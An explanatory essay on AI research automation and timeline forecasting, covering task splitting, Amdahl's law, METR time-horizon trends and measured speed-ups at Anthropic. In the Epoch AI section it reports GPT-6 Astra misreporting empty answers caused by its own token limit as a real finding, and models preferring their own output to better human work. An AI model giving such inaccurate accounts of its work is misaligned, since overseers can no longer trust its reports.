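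The first Polymath project is one of the better human tests of whether a group can share an insight, and it succeeded. But everyone could read the whole discussion, so it wasn't a relay of newcomers or a case of factored cognition. A handful of people, including Gowers and Terence Tao, made most of the comments, and each kept much of the problem in mind while they shared the thinking.

The eighth project split more naturally. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 70 million apart. That limit depended on several quantities that people could improve separately. Some contributors searched by computer for tightly packed patterns of numbers, while others sharpened the estimates in Zhang's argument. Each improvement lowered the limit immediately, and within months the group had reduced it to 4,680, a 15,000-fold improvement. James Maynard then brought it down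 to 600 with a different method, which the group adopted to reach 246. The group made its improvements by sharing the work, but Zhang and Maynard had each found their new approach while working alone.

Tao's Equational Theories Project, which began in 2024, was even better suited to splitting. Its goal was to determine, for each of 4,694 simple algebraic laws, which of the others follow from it. That makes about 22 million separate questions, and Lean checked the answers, so strangers could contribute without having to trust each other. Automated methods settled nearly all of the questions within weeks. The few that needed new constructions took months, and they determined how long the project took.

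In 2010, the fifth Polymath project began work on a problem of Erdős's about sequences of +1s and −1s. The group reduced it to a question about a special kind of sequence, then got stuck. In 2015, a comment on Terence Tao's blog suggested a connection with something he was working on. Tao solved the problem within weeks by combining the group's reduction with recent work by Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł. The group's notes had been public for five years, but they weren't enough to solve the problem until Matomäki and Radziwiłł's work existed and somebody noticed the connection.

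## Which parts of AI research can be split

Forecasters care most about AI research because AI that can do it will help build its own successors. If each generation of models shortens the wait for the next, progress could speed up first in AI and then in every field that uses it. Some economic models predict that automating AI research would compress many years of progress into months, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). The size of the speedup depends on how much of the research AI can take over, and some parts are much easier to split off than others.

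### From code to conclusions

Suppose a company has an idea for making its models better at reading long documents. An engineer writes fast code for it, and a researcher tries it on small models. If the results look good, the company uses the idea in a large training run, and afterwards somebody has to work out whether it helped. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has analysed which parts of this work are cheap to check. The table adds how far each part splits:

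| Part | How far it splits | How cheaply somebody can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as internal tools | Very far, if the specification is clear | Cheaply, with tests |
| Efficiency work | Far for single components, less for a whole training run | Cheaply at small scale, expensively at full scale |
| Small experiments | Far, since many can run at once | Cheaply, if there is a good benchmark |
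| Large training runs | Not far, since every choice affects the same model | Only by paying for a run |
| Choosing ideas | Agents can propose ideas separately, but somebody has to compare them | Slowly, after experiments |
| Interpreting results | Not far, since it depends on how every earlier step went | Often only with another experiment |

Efficiency work can belong to either half of the table. If an agent has an exact specification and a slow version known to work, it can write a faster version and compare the two on small inputs, much as the compiler agents used GCC. But some changes to a full training run also affect what the model learns. For example, reducing the time machines spend waiting for each other speeds up training but may produce a worse model, and measuring how much worse requires an expensive run.

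Greenblatt was unsure how to classify building practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Agents could build thousands of these tasks separately, but it isn't easy to tell whether a task rewards the right behaviour, or how much harm a large share of flawed tasks would do.

Overall, he thinks that little of today's AI research is both easy to check and possible without new ideas. Most of it requires expensive experiments or some research judgement. The two are closely connected, because getting more out of an expensive experiment than the best researchers do requires judgement at least as good as theirs.

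Greenblatt also tried to automate some small AI safety projects. His agents could do pieces of fairly straightforward projects that would have taken a person between a day and a few weeks. Their biggest weakness was poor judgement, such as considering a result good when it wasn't. He often compensated by having them do the project much more thoroughly, which added a lot of low-value work. This is practical when the extra work is reading and coding, but not when it is another large training run.

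### The limit set by the work that remains

Suppose a project used to take one unit of time. AI takes over a share f of the work and does it s times as fast, so that share now takes f/s. The rest still takes 1 − f. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If f is 0.8 and AI does its share ten times as fast, the project goes 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times as fast. Even if AI takes no time at all, the remaining fifth limits the speed-up to 1/0.2 = 5. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table gives the speed-up for other values:

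| Share AI takes over | AI 3 times as fast | AI 10 times as fast | AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 2.9 | 9.2 | 100 |

Handing over 99% of the work to AI instead of 80% makes a modest difference when AI is three times as fast as people, but raises the overall speed-up from 5-fold to 100-fold when AI is extremely fast. The last few tasks that people can't hand over therefore matter far more as AI gets faster.

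The share f also depends on how judgement is spread through the work. If a researcher has to make one decision at the start of a week and another at the end, an agent can do everything in between. If the decisions come every ten minutes, the researcher has to keep reading what the agent has done, and may be quicker doing all the work alone.

Checking also adds to the human share. Suppose people spend a tenth of the original project time reviewing and correcting the 80% of the work that agents do. With agents ten times as fast as people, the speed-up then falls from 3.6 to 1/(0.2 + 0.08 + 0.1), or 2.6.

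### Rearranged work and limited computing power

Researchers do more of the work that AI speeds up, whereas the formula assumes that they do the same work as before in less time. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now try far more ideas (Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

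In a 2026 METR note, Thomas Kwa estimated how much more Anthropic's researchers were getting done, starting from the company's report that it was producing eight times as much code. If coding used to take half of the researchers' time and every project still needed the same mix of code and other work, neither total output nor the amount of code could more than double. An eightfold increase therefore means that the mix has changed or that much of the new code is less valuable.

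Kwa then applied a standard economic model, the Cobb–Douglas function, in which extra code can partly replace other work:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

If β is one half and there is eight times as much code, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. This assumes that each line is as useful as before 2025 and no wordier. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. A reader of his post described testing more product ideas in code than before, but finding good ones about as often as before.

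Computing power may be a tighter limit than labour. Researchers wait for chips much as the laboratories in the previous section wait for experiments, and faster coding and thinking don't shorten the wait. An AI company needs more chips or better-chosen experiments to get further, so judgement about which experiments to run matters much more than the time people spend on it would suggest.

A company could also change the kind of research it does. Greenblatt imagined an AI that could do easily checked tasks a trillion times more cheaply and quickly than people, but was no better than today's AI at anything else. He expected AI progress to speed up massively, probably by a very different route. Enormous numbers of tiny experiments might partly replace today's large ones.

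### How good models are at choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures judgement separately from coding. The person or model being tested designs experiments and draws conclusions, while the same coding agent runs everyone's experiments. The test has eight open-ended AI research problems. Each attempt at a problem ends after 40 hours of computation on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or after 120 hours of real time. The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, and used the best expert attempt at each problem as the standard.

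Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models tested. It was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so if an expert needed all 40 hours of computation, the model would reach the same score in about 17. An average run also cost about a thirtieth as much. But the efficiency estimate is rough because there were only eight problems, and its 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37.

The best models' efficiency doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that, while their final scores doubled every 14.6 months throughout. This could happen if experts make little progress late in an attempt. A model that does slightly better overall would then match an expert's final score much earlier and look far more efficient. The three-month figure may therefore exaggerate how quickly judgement is improving.

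Even so, this was faster than Greenblatt expected. In March 2026 he thought AI was at least several years from using expensive resources more efficiently than the best experts. Seven months later, Opus 5.5 did so on these problems, although 40 hours on one chip is far less compute than a large training run uses.

The design is also good evidence that research can be split. Both people and models could direct experiments without writing the code, and the results were good enough to tell strong researchers from weak ones. But every attempt began with a problem someone else had chosen.

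### Choosing the problem

Models do worse when they have to judge which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. The paper uses 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers strongly preferred one to the other. It estimates that another human researcher would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

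*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) tested whether models choose the same research ideas as people. Six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote over 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with what people in the same fields published in 2026. The models chose broad directions similar to people's, but their concrete approaches matched much less closely.

Both tests treat human choices as correct. A model would lose marks for recognising a good idea that people had missed, so these scores would understate the ability of a model with better judgement than people. This probably matters less for current models, because they also do poorly when people judge their work directly.

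One such test is METR's evaluation design task, described in the opening section, in which staff found none of the AI's designs useful. But Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, another test that Kinniment and colleagues included. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

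### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Ordinary research jobs mix all these skills. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards they use for employees. In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Every task still counted as a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised the work if an employee had submitted it.

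The models were better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments somebody could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities.

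An agent given only the table of results could not have spotted this mistake, but GPT-6 Astra drew the wrong conclusion even though it had set the limit itself. A reviewer could have caught the mistake in minutes by looking at a few of the empty answers.

When Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November, every model failed again. Hong found that the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for any plan to have agents review each other.

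However, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, compared with 65% for Fable 5.1 a few weeks earlier. Changes to the tasks or the grading may explain some of this difference. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, no better than its predecessor in October. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Epoch AI had also dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got them right at the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. AI is therefore taking over this job gradually, starting with the parts that are easiest to specify.

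The remaining human part is getting smaller, but unevenly. Greenblatt suspects that models acquire judgement mainly from pre-training, or from reinforcement learning in the relevant field, and that it transfers poorly between fields. If so, a model could become excellent at choosing experiments for a fixed problem and still be poor at choosing the problem. Companies can train models to choose experiments on small, scored problems, but feedback on the choice of problem may take years.

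### Measuring the speed-up

It has become hard to measure how much AI helps by comparing people who use it with people who don't. METR found that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. It began a second trial in August 2025, but many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) says this probably made AI look less helpful than it was. Some participants also ran several agents at once, so nobody could reliably say how long each task took.

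For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each person had eight working hours to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

This figure leaves out any help that Opus 4.6 was already giving, so the speed-up over working without AI could be larger. But making a script run faster is one of the most favourable kinds of AI research, since people can use a single number to check whether each change worked. The people also knew from the start what they were trying to improve.

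Surveys cover a wider range of work but depend on people's impressions. In May, METR (2026) reported that survey respondents thought AI had made them three times as fast but had increased the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. METR had expected the increase in speed to overstate the increase in value, and suspected that even the answers about value might be too high.

The best evidence about a whole company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

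Part of the evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. Anthropic may have had a slow period before the speed-up, which would make the change look bigger.

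METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One employee thought hiring was the biggest cause.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers go faster. METR kept control of its conclusions, but acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

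In informal polls, the company's employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's estimates imply AI made the company's progress only 1.7 times as fast. If both numbers were right, Amdahl's law would put f at about 0.45, since 1/(0.55 + 0.45/12) is about 1.7. More than half of what sets the company's pace would then be things AI hadn't sped up, such as waiting for training runs. METR considered the polls very loose evidence, so this is only an illustration.

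Lifland and colleagues point out that making a company progress 1.7 times as fast is also much harder than making its employees 1.7 times as productive, because progress depends on computing power too. If labour and computing power counted equally in a Cobb–Douglas function, the employees would need to be about 2.9 (1.7²) times as productive. That is close to Kwa's 2.83, but the match could be luck, since both calculations use an exponent of one half without much evidence.

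These measurements provide little evidence about the parts of research that are hardest to check. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI likewise found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically. A company could be improving its models twice as fast on such tasks while their ability to choose research questions improves much more slowly.

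### Speeding up before full automation

AI can speed up research a good deal while people still make the important decisions. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) criticised the report in May for missing the possibility that a company could become much faster without automating all of its research. By November, METR considered it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). At that stage AI was mainly helping people do research, although staff described early signs of more autonomous work in parts of model training.

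Much of AI progress may not need exceptional judgement. As Greenblatt understands it, a lot of progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, and very fast engineers with mediocre taste would speed it up considerably. AI with moderately better judgement could resemble such engineers. People would supply the ideas and some of the judgement, and agents might do months of work on a project without further help.

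The gains can also build on each other. Suppose a company used to need a year to develop each generation of models. The current generation can do 30% of the work of building the next one in almost no time, and the following three can do 50%, 65% and 80% just as quickly. The next four generations then take 0.7, 0.5, 0.35 and 0.2 years, so all four arrive within 21 months instead of four years, even though people still do a fifth of the work at the end. This assumes that each generation is no harder to build than the last. If good ideas become harder to find, or each model needs a longer training run, the company will lose some of the time it has saved.

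## How the answer moves timeline estimates

Whether long tasks can be split may change a forecast by a few months or by more than a decade, depending on the forecasting method. Forecasters can estimate what training will cost and when developers can afford it, or extrapolate METR's time horizons to the task length that seems necessary for transformative AI. They can also use economic models in which research consists of many separate tasks that AI takes over one after another.

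### Years of computing growth

Cotra's median estimates of the computation needed for training were 10³¹ FLOP on short horizons and 10³⁸ FLOP on long ones, a difference of a factor of 10⁷. The time needed to cover that difference depends on the growth of effective compute, which is the computation available for a training run multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. At the rates given earlier, 3.6-fold a year for computation and threefold for algorithms, effective compute grows about 11-fold a year. It therefore grows tenfold in slightly less than a year, and by a factor of 10⁷ in 6.8 years.

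In 2020 Cotra assumed much slower growth. She expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years after 2025, up to about 1% of US GDP. Together these give roughly 2.5-fold growth a year, so the same seven factors of ten would take about 18 years.

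The table starts from the estimate that a 2026 training run is worth 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods:

| Training horizon | Median cost | Wait at current growth | Wait at Cotra's 2020 growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10³¹ FLOP | 1.8 years (2028) | 4.7 years |
| Medium | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 5.1 years (2031) | 13.6 years |
| Long | 10³⁸ FLOP | 8.5 years (2035) | 22.6 years |

The same disagreement about horizons therefore shifts forecasts by far fewer years than it did in 2020, when Cotra's median date was 2050, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In her mixture model, raising the share of learning that short tasks can provide from q = 0.2 to q = 0.8 cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 150,000. That reduction equals about 5 years of growth at the current rate, but 13 at the rate she assumed.

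But current growth may not last long enough to reach the long-horizon median. Training runs would need more than 50,000 times as much computation as today's, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* lists chip production, investment and energy among the constraints that could soon slow growth. If computation grew only 1.9-fold a year while algorithms kept improving at the same rate, seven factors of ten would take 9.3 years. All these dates depend on Cotra's guess that a transformative model must be about as big as a brain. If a much smaller model is enough, transformative AI could arrive before any of these dates.

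### Eighty hours or a hundred person-years

A forecaster who extrapolates time horizons has to decide how long a horizon AI needs. If all large projects split into pieces of about two working weeks, as in the extreme version of Cotra's argument, 80 hours may be enough. Newman argues in Second Thoughts that software engineering won't be fully automated until AI can lead projects of 100 person-years or more, which is at least 200,000 hours at 2,000 working hours a year.

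The number of doublings from a current horizon h to a required length L is log₂(L/h). Going from 80 to 200,000 hours requires 11.3 doublings. These take 6.6 years at one doubling every 7 months, the long-run rate METR first reported, or 3.4 years at one every 3.6 months.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated the rate with more tasks. The horizon of the best models had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At these rates, the 11.3 doublings would take 6.1, 4.0 and 2.7 years.

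To get dates, we also need a starting point. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Extrapolating from there gives:

| Length AI needs | Doublings | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | 2.7 | October 2026 | February 2027 | August 2027 |
| 2,000 hours | 7.4 | Late 2027 | Autumn 2028 | Early 2030 |
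| 200,000 hours | 14.0 | Mid-2029 | Early 2031 | Autumn 2033 |

The middle row may be the most relevant to AI research. A commenter on Newman's essay who has experience in language model research says that an average project takes three to four months and even major ones rarely take more than nine. The commenter expected that by 2028 AI would be able to automate a project that a company might give to two or three researchers for three to six months, which is roughly 1,000 to 3,000 hours of work.

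The dates in the table are for a 50% chance of success. If the 80% horizon is five times shorter, 80% success comes 2.3 doublings, or 7 to 15 months, later. The starting point is also uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 131 days, starting from the low end would make every date five months later, and starting from the high end almost eleven months earlier.

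A slowdown in growth would delay the longer requirements much more than the shorter ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January update, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of compute spending. If horizons grow tenfold a year until the end of 2027 and threefold a year after that, AI would still reach 80 hours in December 2026, but would reach 200,000 hours in late 2032 instead of spring 2030.

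### How the AI Futures model uses the trend

The AI Futures Project starts with METR's time-horizon trend and guesses how long a horizon AI would need to replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. Someone who thinks large projects split easily will choose a shorter horizon and get an earlier date. The group says data support only some of its model's settings and that the rest are intuitive guesses, which users can change on its website.

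The model then adjusts the trend, since growth could slow if companies run short of chips, money or staff, or speed up as AI helps with research. Even without that help, horizons might grow faster than exponentially. The group expects AI eventually to outperform people on tasks of every length, which would make its time horizon infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so the group prefers a curve on which each doubling is easier than the last.

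A simple version of such a curve shows how much this matters. Suppose the first doubling takes D days and each later one takes a fraction s less time than the one before. Then n doublings take

D × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ) / s

However large n becomes, the total never exceeds D/s, so the horizon becomes infinite after that time. Starting from 12 hours, with a first doubling of 131 days, the waits are:

| Each doubling is shorter by | 80 hours | 200,000 hours | Infinite horizon |
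|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 years | 5.0 years | Never |
| 5% | 0.9 years | 3.7 years | 7.2 years |
| 10% | 0.9 years | 2.8 years | 3.6 years |
| 15% | 0.9 years | 2.1 years | 2.4 years |

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (s = 10%), the time to get from 80-hour tasks to 100-person-year tasks falls from 4.0 years to 1.9. Newman and Cotra could still disagree about the task length AI needs to reach, but their dates would be much closer. The hard question would then be whether s is 0% or 10%, which can't easily be settled with a few years of noisy data.

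Automated coding is only the first stage in the model. In the second, AI's research taste improves until it matches the best human researcher's, and AI can then do all of AI research. The length of this stage depends on how good AI's taste is when coding becomes automated, how fast it improves, and how much a shortage of computing power for experiments slows the project. The model doesn't assume that an AI with a long enough coding horizon can also choose research directions. In the third stage, AI improves itself. The simulations range from superintelligence within months to progress that stalls until the project gets more computing power.

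The dates depend heavily on how the group models these effects. The group's December 2025 model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, mostly because the group had changed how it modelled AI's help with research, and less because of new evidence. With Eli Lifland's settings, the model gave a median of late 2030. He moved his own median to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He gave a 10% chance to dates before mid-2027 and 10% to dates after 2085.

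### Automating research one task at a time

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE base the training requirement for human-level AI on comparisons with the brain, much as Cotra did. But they allow for AI being useful before it reaches that level. They split research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and estimate how much more effective compute AI needs to do all of them than to do the first 20%.

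The models contain a feedback loop. As effective compute rises, AI takes over more tasks, which increases the amount of research. More research produces better algorithms, which raise effective compute further, although each improvement takes more effort than the last.

Suppose AI needs 10,000 times more effective compute to do every task than to do 20% of them. At current growth, with no extra help from AI, that increase takes 3.9 years. Suppose also that the share of tasks AI can do rises by 20 percentage points with each tenfold increase in effective compute, and that AI does its share instantly. Algorithms then improve twice as fast when 50% of research is automated, and ten times as fast when 90% is. Even if computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, the wait falls to 2.1 years.

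In this example, splitting research into tasks shortens the wait by 1.8 years, from the 3.9 years it would be if AI could either do all of the research or not help at all. Splitting also reduces the delay caused by tasks that turn out to be harder than expected. If the last tenth of the tasks needed 100 times more effective compute than expected, that would add 1.9 years at the ordinary pace of progress, but only about five months if AI were already doing the other nine tenths.

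The example exaggerates the benefit because it leaves out diminishing returns and the wait for experiments. Both published models include diminishing returns and count computing power for experiments as a separate input. They also assume that research consists of separate tasks, so they can't be used to test whether it does. If researchers need to run experiments themselves to choose a direction, automating the experiments could make that choice harder.

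With Davidson's preferred settings, the Full Takeoff Model originally predicted human-level AI in 2040. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that recent data bring this forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s, because computing power and algorithms improved faster than Davidson had expected. GATE gives 2034 with its median settings.

### What forecasters changed in 2026

Newman made his forecast in late 2025, when the best models had horizons of about two hours. Reaching 100 person-years would take about 16 doublings, and at seven months per doubling, that would happen around the beginning of 2035. He thought that going from 50% success to full competence could take a few more years, so he expected automated software engineering in the late 2030s. With a four-month doubling time, and without allowing for real-world conditions, his estimate was the early 2030s. He warned that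 both estimates relied on one graph from one study.

His requirement now implies earlier dates because horizons grew faster than either of the rates he used. At four months per doubling, a two-hour horizon in August 2025 would have grown to under six hours by February 2026, but METR estimated 12 hours. Most of the dates in the 200,000-hour row above fall before 2032, even though that row keeps his requirement of 100 person-years.

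In August 2025, Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that GPT-5 had made no large jump and that horizons were growing perhaps 50% faster than in the past. By early 2026, he had raised his estimate of the chance that AI could do all AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

He gave several reasons on Redwood Research's blog. Several models in a row had exceeded his expectations, and agents were completing easily checked software projects that would take people months or years. He believed horizons on that kind of work were already growing faster than exponentially, which made such growth elsewhere more plausible. He also thought better scaffolds could get much more out of existing models, and he expected larger training runs in 2026. But taste still lagged behind, and he thought pre-training, its main source, might be progressing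 two to three times more slowly than AI overall. That helps explain why he still put the chance below a third.

Cotra revised her forecast more quickly. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. A month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, she wrote that this was much too low. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, and she now expected more than 100 hours by December. She kept her 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026. She thought full automation was much more likely within three to five years, but no longer saw a solid trend ruling it out sooner.

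The possibility of splitting tasks directly affected her forecast. She found it very hard to set an upper limit on what AI could do by December, because a task's difficulty might depend on how long it would take a team rather than one person.

AI companies had earlier targets. OpenAI aimed to have a "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Newman thought the second goal was clearly inconsistent with the trend he was using. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal, with a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It still expects to meet the second, but in September people were still choosing the priorities and deciding which results to pursue, the parts that Newman and Greenblatt expect to take longest.

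The biggest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive AI Futures forecast had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. A superhuman AI researcher here means roughly AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. Lifland and colleagues now all think one will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

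Several simple methods gave similar dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend how much each gain in benchmark scores adds to research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Extend how productive employees say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
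| Keep only runs of the AI Futures model that match the speed-up in November | February 2027 |

The first four methods measure how much AI already contributes to research, so they don't need to settle whether AI requires a time horizon of 80 hours or 200,000. But they assume that the remaining research will be as easy to hand over as the work AI has already taken on, which again depends on how long a task AI must be able to complete. The agreement between the four methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they all rely on recent data from the same few companies and METR's estimate of the speed-up is uncertain.

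Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. When they also required the model to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, it gave later dates, because this implied that help from AI had grown more slowly than in most of the runs that matched only the November figure. Mowshowitz (2026) also found the evidence persuasive. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he wrote that a naive extrapolation put fully self-improving AI less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck.

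A 2023 survey of AI academics gave much later dates. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that their median date for human-level AI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. Their answers also changed a lot depending on whether they estimated the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year in which it would reach a given probability. The AI Futures group doubts that most experts have thought much about such forecasts.

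The forecasts may differ partly because they use different milestones, since AI could do all AI research and still be worse than a good lawyer or manager. The academics also answered about three years before METR's November estimate. But if automated research quickly produced AI that was better at everything else, the two milestones would be only a few years apart. The academics' late dates therefore make sense only if AI research is automated much later than the AI Futures group expects, or if its effects spread much more slowly.

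The AI Futures group also extrapolated AI companies' revenue, a method that requires no assumption about task length. Revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing about fourfold annually, and at that rate it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The group gives this estimate some weight but notes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

### How far the time-horizon trend can be trusted

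None of METR's tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, according to a March 2026 note by METR. Both 80 hours and 200,000 hours are therefore longer than anything METR had measured when it estimated the trend, and 200,000 hours is over 6,000 times the length of the longest task. The human times for long tasks are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. METR compared estimates with measured times on other tasks and concluded that about 80% of estimates are within a factor of four of the true length.

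The curve METR fits can also produce counterintuitive results. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. The model had actually failed a few very easy tasks, and fitting those failures had made the curve shallower, which raised its estimated success on long tasks. Leaving out public tasks lowered the horizon estimate to about 7 hours.

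These problems affect the dates less than the horizon itself. If every horizon estimate is twice as high as it should be, each date moves by only one doubling time, or three to six and a half months. Errors in the growth rate matter more. When METR changed its tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, which alone shortens the time needed for the 11.3 doublings from 5.1 years to 4.0.

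A doubling may also not be the same amount of progress at every length. Drew Nguyen and Fithian found that going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Difficulty was flat between 2 and 30 minutes but otherwise rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. They therefore don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they see no particular reason for the pattern to continue with longer tasks, where difficulty might level off again or rise more steeply.

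This is closely related to the disagreement between Cotra and Newman. If a 1,000-hour project is mostly a bundle of 80-hour tasks, difficulty should level off beyond 80 hours. If long projects require skills that shorter ones don't, difficulty should keep rising at the same rate or faster. At one doubling every 131 days, going from 80 hours to 100 person-years would take 4.0 years. It would take 2.0 years if each doubling beyond 80 hours were half as hard as those before that point, and 8.1 years if each were twice as hard.

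Gregory Lewis's *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) makes a more general criticism. Each extra degree on a thermometer means the same increase in temperature, but no measure of AI ability has equal steps like this. A straight line on METR's graph therefore doesn't show that ability is growing steadily. A forecaster can avoid some of this problem by predicting a concrete event, such as a company replacing its programmers, but still has to guess where on the graph that event lies.

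Outside software, the time a task takes a person can be a much worse guide to how hard it is for an AI agent. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer through its screen. Agents found 76% of the tasks that would take a skilled person more than two hours hard, but also 44% of those that would take less than half an hour. The short tasks often require an agent to see what is on the screen and interact with it correctly, which people find easy. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) also treats time horizons as summaries of a particular benchmark, not as fixed properties of a model.

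METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and background knowledge. If horizons in some occupation are a thousand times shorter than on METR's tasks but grow at the same rate, AI will reach any given horizon in that occupation ten doublings later. That is a delay of 2.4 years if horizons double every 89 days, or 5.4 years if they double every 196 days.

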